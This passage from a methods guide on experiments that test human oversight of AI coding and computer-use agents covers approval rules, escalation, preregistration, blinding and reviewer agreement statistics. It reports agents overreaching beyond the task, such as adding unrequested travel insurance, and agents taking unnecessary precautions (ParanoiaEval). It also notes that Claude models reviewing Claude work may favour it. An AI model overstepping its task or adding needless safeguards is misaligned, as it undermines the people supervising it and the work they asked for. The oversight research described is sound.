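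People then approved most of the overreach that their "ask" rules sent back to them. Of the 245 overreach actions the rules group faced, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 became prompts. Participants approved 133 of those. If they had approved each action only as often as the first group did, the rules group would have blocked about 61% of overreach, roughly the same as the first group. Most of the shortfall therefore came from approvals at the prompts, and little of it came from careless "allow" rules.

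Selection accounts for some of the high approval rate. People who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, so the prompts went to people who were more open to such actions. But selection cannot explain the 20-point difference in the amount of overreach blocked, because that measure includes every automatic block. The rarity of overreach can't explain it either, because overreach made up 52% of the prompts in the rules group and 39% in the first group, and people usually catch more of something when it is more common.

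People who had set rules may have felt protected and paid less attention. Or writing rules may have encouraged them to consider what they wanted the assistant to do instead of what the task required. Yan's data cannot distinguish these explanations. A future trial could add a group whose members write rules, learn that the rules will not apply, and then approve every action themselves. If that group also approved more overreach, writing the rules would be the likely cause.

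### Weaknesses in the design

Yan did not assign everyone at random. After exclusions, the first 100 people to finish included 34 in the first group, 44 in the escalation group and only 16 in the rules group. Yan then recruited more people and put them all in the rules group, which added 19. If the later recruits were more trusting than the earlier ones, that difference could be mistaken for an effect of the rules.

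To check this, Yan repeated the analysis with only the 94 people from the original random assignment and found a larger gap. The rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the first group (9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than the escalation group (4.4 to 33.5). Based on these figures, the original 16 members of the rules group blocked about 35% of overreach and the later recruits about 44%. The later recruits therefore did not create the main result, since adding them raised the rules group's blocking rate.

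The small size of the original rules group is a separate concern that this check does not address. If every procedure had the same chance of selection, the probability that a particular group would have 16 or fewer of the 94 people would be below 0.1%. Even if all six people excluded from the first 100 had belonged to the rules group, the probability would be only about 1%. Either the chances were unequal or more people gave up on the version with the extra setup step. Yan reports how many people completed sessions but not how many started under each procedure, so readers cannot tell which happened.

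The procedures also differed in several ways at once. Participants in the escalation group knew the assistant escalated uncertain actions, which gave them a reason to be suspicious of every prompt. Their result also depended on an unusually good filter, since the model escalated all seven overreach actions. If it had allowed one, the group would have blocked about 46% of them on average instead of 54%. A different model or set of rule categories could therefore change the ranking of the three procedures.

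Some of the overreach was arguably welcome. In the group that approved every action, 30 of 34 people (88%) allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight, as did all 31 people in the rules group who received that prompt. But the call does not explain the difference between the groups. The gap is slightly wider when the call is excluded, with the first group blocking 68% of overreach and the rules group blocking about 45% (calculated from the published counts).

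For all seven actions, participants may also have knowingly approved something unrequested. Yan told them that there were no right or wrong answers and asked them to decide as if supervising a new assistant. The instructions did not ask them to block everything the task had not authorised. Someone who approved the $12 travel insurance may have noticed that nobody requested it and wanted it anyway. The trial therefore measures how much unrequested activity went ahead under each procedure, but not how often people failed to recognise it. Reviewers in a coding experiment need to know whether to block everything unauthorised or use their own judgement.

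Yan also measured how often outcomes matched the preferences people had stated before the task. Agreement was 75.2% in the first group and 74.1% in the escalation group. The estimate for the rules group was 3.3 points below the escalation group, with an interval from 10.8 points below to 4.2 above. The results thus show no sign that the rules gave people more of what they wanted, though participants reported feeling highly in control under all three procedures. Developers can write narrower rules, for a single folder or command, and might use "ask" less often.

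### Four strategies on the live web

Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared four strategies for computer-use agents with 48 participants, but the abstract does not state whether each participant used one strategy or all four. If each person used one, equal groups would contain 12 people, and a comparison of two such groups would miss a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations about half the time. If everyone used all four, the comparison would be more precise, but carry-over from one strategy to the next could have affected the results.

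The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and how closely the person stayed involved. Problematic actions were rarer under the plan-based strategies, but participants did not favour any one strategy overall in their ratings. The differences that depended on context were clearest in trust. Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggested that people intervened when a risky moment seemed to need their judgement.

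Comparing how well people corrected problematic actions would need care even with perfect random assignment, because only people whose agent did something problematic had a chance to correct it. If planning prevents the obvious problems, the remaining ones may be harder to recognise, which would make people using plans look worse at correcting them. Yan's comparison of approval rates at the prompts has the same weakness. A safer main outcome is the share of all tasks in which a problematic action went uncorrected, because it counts everyone in each group.

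### What the preregistration has to fix

After seeing the results, a researcher could drop the airport call, recruit a few more people or switch to a different outcome, and give a plausible reason for each. Preregistration fixes these choices beforehand. The table gives invented entries for a trial that compares two oversight procedures for a coding agent, approval of every action and automated review with escalation.

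| Item | Example entry | What a vague entry would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Share of the bad scenarios that go ahead, for each reviewer | Reporting whichever of misses, false blocks or time looks best |
| Scenario set | 36 scenarios in a locked file, with consequence levels | Dropping scenarios that favour the other procedure |
| Reference answers | "Approve" or "block" for each scenario, and a rule for disputes | Relabelling a popular overreach action as acceptable |
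| Exclusions | People who fail a short code-reading test before assignment | Removing reviewers whose results don't fit |
| Stopping rule | 100 reviewers per group or 30 November, whichever comes first | Recruiting until a difference appears |
| Versions | Exact model identifier, tool release, prompts and settings | Combining results from different agents |
| Margin for "no worse" | Misses at most 5 percentage points higher | Calling any unclear difference "no worse" |

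The definition of the outcome has to be detailed enough for someone else to calculate it. Bennett and colleagues award two points for each test of a core function and one for each test of an unusual case, then average the results over seven tasks. They also specify that if the detailed test records are unusable, they will score each task by the share of its tests that pass. Measures of behaviour need equally detailed definitions. One participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues ran the available tests and assumed the code was correct when they passed. The researchers coded each participant's prompts, tests and inspections by whether they produced evidence relevant to the planted defect. If a plan listed only "careful checking" as the measure, researchers could decide after seeing the results whether running those tests counted.

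Reviewers could look up the scenarios and reference answers if experimenters published them before the study ended. Registries can keep part of a plan private until then. For example, the registry entry for the trial by Bennett and colleagues has a hidden section describing features that participants were not supposed to know about, such as the rules for a bonus draw.

Exclusion rules need care in oversight studies. Researchers often remove people who finish implausibly fast, and Yan's preregistered rules, based on session length and survey answers, reduced 121 submissions to 113. But a procedure may encourage people to approve prompts without reading them, and removing those people would hide its main weakness. Excluding people based on tests given before assignment is safer because the procedure cannot have affected the results.

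A stopping rule matters because each extra look at the results adds a chance of a false alarm. If two procedures are equal and the analyst tests once at the 5% level, they will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time. If the analyst also tests halfway and stops if that result is significant, the false alarm rate rises to about 8%. Yan's paper does not list the decision to extend recruitment among the steps that followed the preregistration. A rule such as "recruit until each group has 40 complete sessions, always assigning at random" would have dealt with uneven group sizes without adding a batch of recruits to only one group.

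The plan must also identify the exact versions of the model and tools. The registry entry by Bennett and colleagues lists the models as Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, but Anthropic reuses those names for successive versions. The researchers submitted the entry on 7 August 2026, the day the intervention began, and the registry made it public on 10 August, two days after the experiment ended. Registering even a week earlier would have removed any doubt about whether the registration came before the intervention.

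A preregistration also helps readers separate planned tests from explanations that came later. Yan planned the comparison of how much overreach was blocked, but labels as exploratory the analyses of people's rules and their decisions at the prompts. The explanation based on the 114 "ask" rules fits the data well, but a new trial still needs to test it.

### When one procedure is "no worse"

Teams often want to adopt a cheaper procedure if it is about as safe as the old one. To show that it is, experimenters have to choose a margin, the biggest loss they would accept, and check that the whole confidence interval excludes any larger loss. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small study can miss a large loss. If the margin is 5 points and the interval for the change in H, the share of bad work blocked, runs from −3 to +4, the new procedure passes. If the interval runs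 from −9 to +10, the result is inconclusive.

The margin can come from the cost formula. Suppose escalation saves 30 seconds per scenario, worth $0.75 at $90 an hour. If 1% of scenarios are bad and each miss costs $1,500, each percentage-point drop in H costs $0.15 per scenario. Ignoring false blocks, the saving justifies a drop of up to 5 points. If each miss costs $15,000, the margin is only half a point, and few studies could test a margin that small.

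Yan set no margin and therefore does not claim that the groups were equivalent in completing required actions. In the originally randomized sample, the interval for the difference ran from 1.9 points lower in the rules group than in the escalation group to 3.4 points higher. A 2-point margin would just allow a claim that the rules group was "no worse", but choosing that margin after seeing the interval would mean choosing the conclusion as well.

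### A software example in two phases

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) studied whether code written with AI assistance is harder for the next developer to change. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, 75 other developers each received one of the resulting versions at random and extended it without AI. Of the 151 developers who completed the two phases, 95% were professionals. The experiment did not compare oversight procedures, and its data are from late 2024 and early 2025, before coding agents were common.

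Only the second phase used random assignment to compare AI-assisted code with other code. In the first phase, the researchers assigned people to AI partly according to their preferences, so that fewer would break the rules. As a result, the AI group contained more Java beginners. People using AI finished 30.7% faster at the median, but the groups already differed in other ways. In the second phase, the median time was 136 minutes for the 40 people who extended AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the 35 who extended other code. The interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for AI-assisted code, so the experiment doesn't show whether it takes more or less time to change.

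Experimenters could adapt this design to test oversight by randomly assigning reviewers to procedures in the first phase, letting them accept or reject an agent's changes, and giving the resulting code to new developers in the second. The second phase would reveal problems that a reference answer can miss, such as code that works but is hard to extend. Experimenters would need to account for dropout in both phases. In the original study, only 75 of the 225 people assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution. If messy code makes more people give up, comparing only those who finish will make that code look easier to work with than it is.

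Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2024) published their plan beforehand in *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?*, so readers can compare it with what happened. The plan called for 64 people per group in the second phase, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75 people in total, the chance was about 57%. The researchers report this shortfall, which helps readers avoid mistaking the unclear result for evidence of no effect.

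Borg and colleagues also changed several planned measurements. The plan defined completion time as the time from receiving the task to submitting it, but 73 of 151 participants said they had taken breaks. The researchers asked for estimates of the time actually worked, used 67 of these in place of the recorded times, and removed 11 values above 16 hours. They also lowered two thresholds in their code-quality score to suit small tasks, and measured test coverage by lines instead of statements. They replaced the planned rank-based test of participants' self-rated productivity with a comparison of averages.

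None of these changes obviously favours either group. Borg and colleagues explain the new time measure and disclose the changes to the code-quality score and test coverage in their methods description. The most useful record of deviations is a single list giving each planned step, what was done instead, the reason, the date, and whether the researchers had seen any results by group. Where possible, researchers should also run the original analysis and report both results.

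### Preregistration and registered reports

Borg and colleagues' 2024 plan was a registered report, a form of preregistration in which reviewers for a journal or conference assess the question and methods before data collection. If they accept the plan, the venue usually agrees to publish the study whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan or justify their changes. In an ordinary preregistration, researchers place a dated plan in a registry, and no outside expert has to assess it.

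Early review lets experimenters fix mistakes that they could not repair later. For example, a reviewer might notice a missing margin or an unclear reference answer before the first participant arrives. Acceptance in advance also means that a study still gets published if it finds no benefit from a popular procedure. However, experimenters may wait months for approval, and the agent they planned to study may change in the meantime.

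### Keeping up with changing agents

Critics of preregistration can argue that agents change faster than researchers can run registered studies. Borg and colleagues, for example, published their plan in August 2024 and finished collecting data in January 2025, but they acknowledge that their results predate the rise of coding agents. A team choosing an oversight procedure for a current agent could reasonably question whether to rely on a study of older tools.

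Preregistration need not take long. Yan generated the model's decisions on 3 August 2026 and recruited participants on 4 and 5 August, with a preregistration in place before the main data collection. That trial was fast because it used a short simulation and participants without specialist skills. Recruiting professional developers and giving them hours of realistic work takes much longer, with or without preregistration.

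Experimenters can also record the agent's actions once and show the same recordings to every reviewer, so an update during the study cannot change the scenarios. Yan's trial did this with both the scripted actions and the reviewing model's decisions. Other researchers can later reuse the recordings with new reviewers, or add scenarios from a newer agent and see whether the ranking of procedures holds. But the recordings contain only the old agent's mistakes. If newer agents make fewer obvious errors and introduce more silent defects, a procedure that did well on the recordings may do worse in use. A trial of plan approval still needs a live agent that can respond to changes in the plan.

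Experimenters studying live agents can add dated amendments to the preregistered plan. If a vendor withdraws the model halfway through recruitment, for example, the experimenters record the date, the replacement model and the reason before examining any results by group. They keep assigning people to all the procedures at random, so that each procedure is tested with both models, and analyse the two periods separately and together. If the second period included only one procedure, as Yan's later recruitment did, nobody could separate the effect of the new model from that of the procedure.

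## Blinding reviewers and graders

Blinding means withholding outside information that could sway the judgement of reviewers or graders. A grader who knows that a change came from the procedure the research team favours may score it generously without meaning to. A preregistered plan stops researchers from fitting the analysis to the results, but it does not prevent this bias.

### What experimenters can hide

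| Information | Hide it from reviewers? | Hide it from graders? | Risk if people know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a person or an AI wrote the code | Possible, though they usually know at work | Yes | They hold the same code to different standards |
| Which model wrote it | Yes, unless they would know at work | Yes | They rely on the model's reputation |
| Whether it contains a defect | Always | Yes, if they judge the code itself | They find what they expect to find |
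| The hypothesis | Partly, with a general description of the study | Yes | They try to help, or try harder than usual |
| The procedure (the condition) | No | Usually, once the traces are gone | They favour the procedure they like |
| Other people's verdicts | Yes, unless the procedure includes them | Yes, until they have given their own | They copy each other |

Reviewers can't be blind to the procedure they are using, because there is no placebo for a procedure such as plan approval. In a between-group study, experimenters can at least avoid telling reviewers what the other groups do, as Bennett and colleagues did in their trial of AI coding tools.

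Graders can usually be blind to the procedure because they work after the review and see only what the reviewers produced, such as a decision, a written reason or the final code. In the Consensus Control comparison, for example, graders were blind to the format.

Hiding the hypothesis takes careful wording. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed developers about reviewing human-written and AI-written pull requests. The study description mentioned the comparison, and the questions about human work always came first. Respondents could therefore have exaggerated the contrast, and the paper does not attribute the differences to authorship alone.

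### Whether an author label changes the review

Hiding who wrote the code is worthwhile only if knowing changes people's judgement, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. A random label on each piece described the author as an entry-level or a principal engineer, and the commit message said whether the author had used AI.

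The AI label had no detectable effect. The estimated change in ratings of the author's competence was −0.03 on a standardised scale, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.06. Labelling the author as senior raised competence ratings by 0.18 and ratings of the code by 0.15. Neither label affected how many comments reviewers left. They did not have to approve or reject the code, so the experiment can't show whether either label would change that decision.

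Butler and colleagues did not check whether each participant had noticed the AI label. Reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written responses to code with the label and 7 of 236 responses to code without it, so at least some had noticed the label. If many others overlooked it, the experiment would have underestimated the label's effect.

Butler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a large Chinese technology company, in which reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. Nearly all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves. The penalty did not appear at Microsoft, perhaps because 98% of participants there used AI to write code. Both experiments described a person using AI as a tool, so neither shows how people would treat code from an agent working largely alone.

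A label can also change what reviewers look for without changing their average rating. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, 12 participants (37.5%) applied different criteria to code labeled as written by a language model. Those who trusted AI expected fewer logical errors and more quality problems, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic. A label could therefore help one reviewer find a silent defect and cause another to miss it.

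### Removing the traces

Experimenters usually combine redaction, neutral codes, reformatting and shuffled order.

Redaction means deleting whatever identifies the source. Many agents add identifying text to their work. To find agents' pull requests on GitHub, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) searched for traces such as the co-author line that Claude Code adds and links to the websites of Cursor and Codex. Experimenters can use a similar list of traces to decide what to delete. They also need to check account names, file paths and leftover debugging files.

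The largest test of redaction in real code review took place at Google in 2019. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, 2021) describes a browser extension that hid code authors' names from 300 engineers during 5,217 reviews. The extension could not remove names from phone notifications or linked bug reports, so the engineers had to filter their email and avoid looking at phone notifications. It also sometimes deleted too much, including web addresses that reviewers needed. Experimenters should therefore have someone try to review a few redacted scenarios before the study starts.

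Neutral codes replace names such as "plan approval, reviewer 12" with random labels. Someone who does no grading keeps the key. Giving each grader a different set of codes makes it harder for graders to compare notes.

Reformatting means running all the code through the same automatic formatter, so that spacing and the order of imports no longer differ by source, but many other clues to authorship remain. *AICD Bench* (2026), a test of software that detects AI-written code, lists unusually descriptive names, uniform comments and perfectly consistent type annotations among the possible signs. Nirob (2026), in *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, trained detectors on features of this kind using a dataset of 600,000 code samples. Given one AI-written and one human-written sample, the best detector would rank them correctly 99.5% of the time, though people may not notice the same features. Rewriting names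 and comments would hide more clues, but it would also change the code's readability, which is part of what graders judge.

Shuffling the items prevents graders from working out an item's source from its position, as they could if all the work from one procedure came first. It also spreads any drift in the graders' standards across the procedures.

### Asking people to guess

Experimenters can test blinding by asking people to guess the hidden information. At Google, Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked reviewers after each approval how sure they were of the author's identity, and asked them to name the author unless they were uncertain.

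| | Ordinary reviews | Readability reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 76.6% | 4.6% |
| Uncertain | 21.3% | 95.1% |
| Wrong guess | 2.1% | 0.4% |

In ordinary reviews, 97% of the reviewers who guessed the author's identity were right. The most common clues were the part of the codebase and the nature of the change, neither of which an experimenter can easily hide. The next most common was contact between the author and reviewer, usually initiated by the author. Readability reviews check whether a change follows good practice in a particular programming language, and Google assigns their reviewers at random from a pool of qualified engineers. These reviewers rarely know the author or the project, so hiding the author's name was nearly always enough to keep the author anonymous.

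To check blinding in experiments on coding agents, experimenters usually ask graders to guess, for example, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Chance alone can produce many correct answers, so experimenters need to compare guesses about both kinds of work. Suppose a grader sees 50 changes by agents and 50 by people, and guesses "agent" for 40 of the agents' changes and 35 of the people's. She is right only 55 times out of 100, so she can barely tell them apart, although her guesses about the agents' changes alone would suggest that blinding had failed.

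People's confidence cannot replace this test. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions, quotes one developer who claimed to have recognised a largely AI-written pull request after five minutes and another who suspected that a comment was AI-written but could not prove it. Neither quotation shows how often such impressions are correct.

The best time to ask reviewers and graders whether a human or an agent wrote a change is after their last decision, because the question draws attention to authorship. But by then, a grader who disliked a change may guess "agent" for that reason, so a correct guess does not prove that she knew the source when she scored it. Asking for the reason behind the guess helps to distinguish a recognizable sign of the source from a general impression of quality.

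### Maintainers and patches of unknown origin

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, used blinding in a study of whether project maintainers would accept agents' work. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest judged 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models. The patches were for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from open-source projects. The benchmark's automated grader runs tests to determine whether an agent has solved an issue.

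The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of their projects. METR told them that people had written some of the patches but did not tell them which ones. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests, and asked them not to object to missing tests.

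The maintainers would have refused to merge about half of the patches that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some rejections were about style or project standards, but others were for more serious problems, where the patch did not fix the issue or broke other code.

To make the adjustment, METR also had the maintainers review 47 original human patches that the projects had already merged. They approved only 68% of these, so a rejection is not always evidence of poor work by an agent. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which raised a rate of 34% to 50%. This reduced the average gap between the test results and the maintainers' decisions from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2.

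Maintainers judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, which suggests that many refusals concerned finishing touches. Some refusals may also reflect changes in a project's standards, since the maintainers were looking at old issues.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers approve acceptable agent patches as often as the human ones, and never approve unacceptable patches. Let a be the share of a model's patches that are acceptable, and f the chance that a maintainer approves an unacceptable one. Then

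approval rate = 0.68a + f(1 − a), so a = (approval rate − f) / (0.68 − f)

With an approval rate of 34%, the share of acceptable patches (a) is 50% if reviewers never approve bad patches, but only 41% if they approve 10% of them. The human patches can't be used to estimate this false approval rate (f), because the projects had accepted all of them. Estimating it would require mixing in patches known to be bad.

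The baseline is also imprecise. With 47 patches, an observed rate of 68% is compatible with a true rate from about 54% to 80%. A model's 34% would become 63% if the true rate were 54%, and 43% if it were 80%. METR's error bars do not include this uncertainty.

METR acknowledges that the maintainers may have worked out where some patches came from. They might have recognised a human patch because it was already in their project, or an agent's patch by its style. If recognition made them more willing to approve the human patches, the baseline was too high and the adjusted scores understated the agents' performance. METR's report does not include a guessing test, which would have helped to show how often the maintainers recognised a patch's source.

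The comparison was also unequal in a way that blinding could not fix, because agents had one attempt at each issue, while human developers can usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore does not present the result as a comparison under equal conditions. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so maintainers may refuse a different share of patches from current agents.

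### Hidden labels in ParanoiaEval

Coding agents sometimes take precautions that a task does not need, such as backing up files that version control already protects. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether this bothers developers, using 800 runs in which an agent had completed its task. A language model judge had labelled half of these runs as containing an unnecessary precaution.

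Twenty experienced developers rated 80 runs each, so that every run received two ratings. They saw the runs in random order and did not know which model had produced them or what the judge had decided, so they could not copy the judge's decision or favor a model they liked. They gave runs with unnecessary precautions an average satisfaction rating of 2.58 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for the others. They would have accepted the output as it was in 38% of cases with such precautions and 78% of cases without them.

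Luo and colleagues also asked the developers to mark any unnecessary actions, which would have given them a good idea of what the study was about. The repeated questions about manipulation in the study by Tang and colleagues probably had the same effect.

Blinding also did not control for other differences between the two sets of runs. The agents' behaviour determined which runs contained unnecessary precautions, so those runs may also have been longer or messier. Luo and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing runs of both kinds from the same task where possible. A stronger test would add or remove the precaution in a single run and randomly assign each developer to see one of the two versions.

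### When the report gives away the condition

Some procedures leave traces that nobody can remove without removing the procedure. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) studied whether agents' work is easier to review when the request includes a detailed contract stating the objective, the files the agent may change, the tests it must run and the evidence it must report. The comparison was an ordinary request like one a colleague might write.

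Two Claude models worked on ten small tasks in a program of about 600 lines, producing 64 work packages, each made up of the code changes and the agent's report. Sixty of them formed 30 pairs with the same task and model but a different type of request. The other four came from a contract that also required a fixed report template.

Three language model reviewers scored every package, which gave 192 reviews. Schmalbach shuffled the packages before each of the three rounds and assigned new codes. Reviewers saw the code changes, the visible test results, the report and a task description that was the same for both types of request. They did not see the contract, the name of the condition or the results of the hidden tests. Schmalbach also redacted file paths that could reveal the condition.

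All 64 packages passed the hidden tests, and no agent changed a file outside its limits, so the contract had no room to improve the code. It did improve the reports, whose average score for evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5. Scores rose in 22 of the 30 pairs and fell in none. The share of reviewers who would accept the work without changes rose from 86% to 93%, a difference that could be due to chance.

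Redaction could not hide the shape of the reports:

| Content of the report | Ordinary request | Contract | Contract with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files, with reasons | 7% | 93% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Remaining risks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Checklist for the reviewer | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A reviewer who guessed "contract" whenever a report listed the changed files with reasons would have been right about 93% of the 60 matched packages. A section on remaining risks identified the template perfectly. Reviewers could notice that the reports came in distinct kinds, and prefer one of them, without knowing the names of the conditions.

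Schmalbach acknowledges that blinding can only be partial when the experiment is testing the structure of the report. Rewriting every report in the same format would hide the condition, but it would also remove much of what the contract had changed. Experimenters can instead divide the grading between two groups. One group assesses the code without seeing a report. The other uses the reports to look for planted defects, and experimenters check what they find against a reference answer. The second group knows what kind of report they have, but the experiment measures whether they find the defects rather than what they think of the report.

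### Language models as substitute reviewers

Schmalbach's pilot needed no human reviewers, and the main reason to work this way is cost. *From Code to Courtroom* (2025) argues that language models could become cheap, scalable substitutes for people who evaluate software. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) used a language model to assess 176,613 review comments, too many for people to read.

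Some kinds of blinding are also easier with models. A model in a new session has no memory of earlier scenarios and cannot learn about the study from a colleague. Schmalbach gave up part of this advantage by showing each reviewer eight packages at once, and one reviewer attributed a detail of one task to a different task. The mistake did not affect the result because Schmalbach used the median of three reviewers' scores.

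There is good evidence that a model can answer a narrow grading question. ParanoiaEval gave a judge model a description of what the task required and examples that people had labelled, then used it to classify whether an agent had taken a particular kind of unnecessary precaution. On 200 other runs, the judge matched the label agreed by human experts 96.5% of the time, and agreement remained high after a correction for chance.

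That result supports using models as graders but doesn't show that they can replace human reviewers in a test of oversight procedures. Such a test has to show whether people get tired of prompts, skim long reports or trust an agent too much, and a model may do none of these things. The model overseers in the restaurant experiment by Chen, Zheng and colleagues became stricter when they saw a detailed account of an assistant's checks, but people might find it reassuring and approve more. A model's running time also doesn't measure intervention time, which is why Schmalbach did not measure review time.

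A model may also favour work that resembles its own. Schmalbach's study used Claude models as the agents, as the reviewers, and as the assistant that ran the experiment, calculated the statistics and drafted the paper. Comparing matched pairs removes any preference that applies equally to both types of request, but it would not remove a specific preference that Claude models might have for the orderly reports that the contract produces.

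GitHub records suggest that the pairing of author and reviewer could affect the review. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that 35.0% of the comments by CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, on Claude Code's pull requests suggested restructuring the code, compared with 10.5% of its comments on Copilot's. However, the pull requests may have differed in ways that explain the gap. An experimenter can avoid this uncertainty by giving identical changes to reviewer models from several companies.

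Models are most useful before the main study, when they can find unclear instructions, scenarios that are too easy and clues that redaction missed. An experimenter can ask a model to guess the condition from the redacted material. If it guesses well, the experimenter should look for the clue it used, but people may still be able to guess the condition even if the model can't. If model reviewers prefer one procedure, that is only a reason to test it with people. Schmalbach says the most important next step is a repeat with human reviewers on some of the work.

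### The cost of blinding

At work, reviewers usually know who wrote a change and use that knowledge. The Google engineers could reveal an author's name when they needed it, and did so in only 47 of more than 5,000 reviews. In one of these, for example, the author had added themselves to the list of people with authority over some code, and the reviewer could not judge the change without knowing who the author was.

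Of the engineers' 233 comments about the main drawback, 48% mentioned missing context, such as the author's reason for the change or familiarity with that code. A third of the 198 comments about benefits mentioned more thorough reviews. Reviewers who could not rely on the author's expertise had to look more closely at the code.

After adjusting for differences between the reviews, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no reliable difference in review time between engineers who could see names and those who could not. During the study, time per change rose from 3.5 to 4.4 minutes for engineers who could not see names and from 4.1 to 4.5 minutes for the control group, who could. Knowing that they were in a study may have made everyone more careful. Without a control group, the researchers could have attributed the whole increase to hiding names.

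A blinded review shows how people judge code when they have little information besides the code itself. This suits a study like METR's, which tests whether agents' patches meet a project's standards. But a team choosing an oversight procedure needs to know how well reviewers will do when they know that an agent wrote the code. Hiding that fact could affect what they check and how readily they block a change, so the blinded result might not apply to the team's actual reviews.

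For most tests of oversight procedures, it therefore makes sense to tell reviewers that an agent wrote the code and give them the context they would normally have. Experimenters should still hide the defects, the reference answers and the expected result, and keep graders blind wherever they can. If they suspect that knowing the author matters, they can test it by telling a random half of the reviewers under each procedure that an agent wrote the code and not telling the other half who wrote it. If plan approval, for example, does better than the other procedures only when reviewers aren't told the source, that advantage is a poor reason for a team to adopt it.

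## Reviewer agreement, sample size and analysis

Two reviewers using the same procedure often decide differently about the same scenario, and the judges who set the reference answers often disagree too. Experiments on oversight have to allow for these disagreements, and agreement statistics measure how often they occur. Experimenters use these statistics mainly to check reference answers and grading, but they also show how much a result may depend on who took part.

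### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of scenarios on which two people make the same decision. It is easy to understand, but it can be high just because both people approve almost everything. Two people who each approve a random 95 of 100 scenarios without reading them will agree on about 90.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement to expect if the two people decided independently but each kept their own approval rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. This invented example has two reviewers judging two sets of 100 scenarios:

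| | Mostly acceptable work | Evenly mixed work |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 92 | 47 |
| Both block | 2 | 47 |
| Only one blocks | 6 (3 each way) | 6 (3 each way) |
| Percentage agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |

In the mostly acceptable set, each reviewer approves 95 scenarios and blocks 5, so Pe is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The reviewers' agreement exceeds chance by 3.5 percentage points out of a possible 9.5, so kappa is 0.37. In the evenly mixed set, it exceeds chance by 44 points out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.88. The gap between the kappas reflects a real difference in how often the reviewers agree on which scenarios to block. When one reviewer blocks a scenario, the other also blocks it 47 times out of 50 in the evenly mixed set, but only 2 times out of 5 in the mostly acceptable set.

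Five blocks per reviewer is very little evidence, though. A rough 95% interval for the lower kappa runs from about zero to nearly 0.8, compared with 0.79 to 0.97 for the higher one. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide for language researchers, recommends reporting such intervals with every agreement figure.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, alpha is also 0.37 and 0.88. Alpha and kappa are only approximately equivalent when two people judge every item, although James describes them as equivalent. Kappa keeps each person's approval rate separate, while alpha pools everyone's decisions. If one reviewer blocks 10 of 100 scenarios and the other blocks those 10 and 20 more, kappa is 0.41 and alpha is 0.38.

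Cohen's kappa suits two reviewers who have judged the same scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more reviewers, with missing decisions, and with ratings on a scale, where 5 versus 6 counts as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 6. In an oversight experiment, many reviewers usually judge overlapping sets of scenarios, so alpha is the better choice. Experimenters should calculate it separately for each procedure, because pooling would mix disagreement between reviewers with differences between procedures.

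Many papers attach a verbal label to the agreement coefficient. On Landis and Koch's scale, which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reproduces, 0.37 is "fair" and 0.88 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries between labels were arbitrary.

### When kappa is low despite high agreement

Kappa is often low when people give nearly everything the same grade. Shi and colleagues had two people grade 56 pieces of coding-agent work from 0 to 2. Kappa for readability was 0.000, although all the grades were within one point of the reference. The second result shows little, because someone who gave every piece a 1 would also have been within one point every time.

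In a more extreme case from outside software, *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for the first and on all 14 for the second. When both raters give every item the same single score, expected agreement (Pe) is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero, so the second kappa is undefined. Such data can't show whether the raters would agree about an exception, because no item received a different score.

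One of the two main remedies researchers have proposed is a prevalence-adjusted kappa, which sets Pe to 0.5 for a choice between two options, so the result is 2Po − 1. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) used it in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a study of a career-reflection chatbot. Two people coded whether each of the chatbot's messages challenged the user, and very few messages did. Kappa was 0.34, and the adjusted kappa was 0.86.

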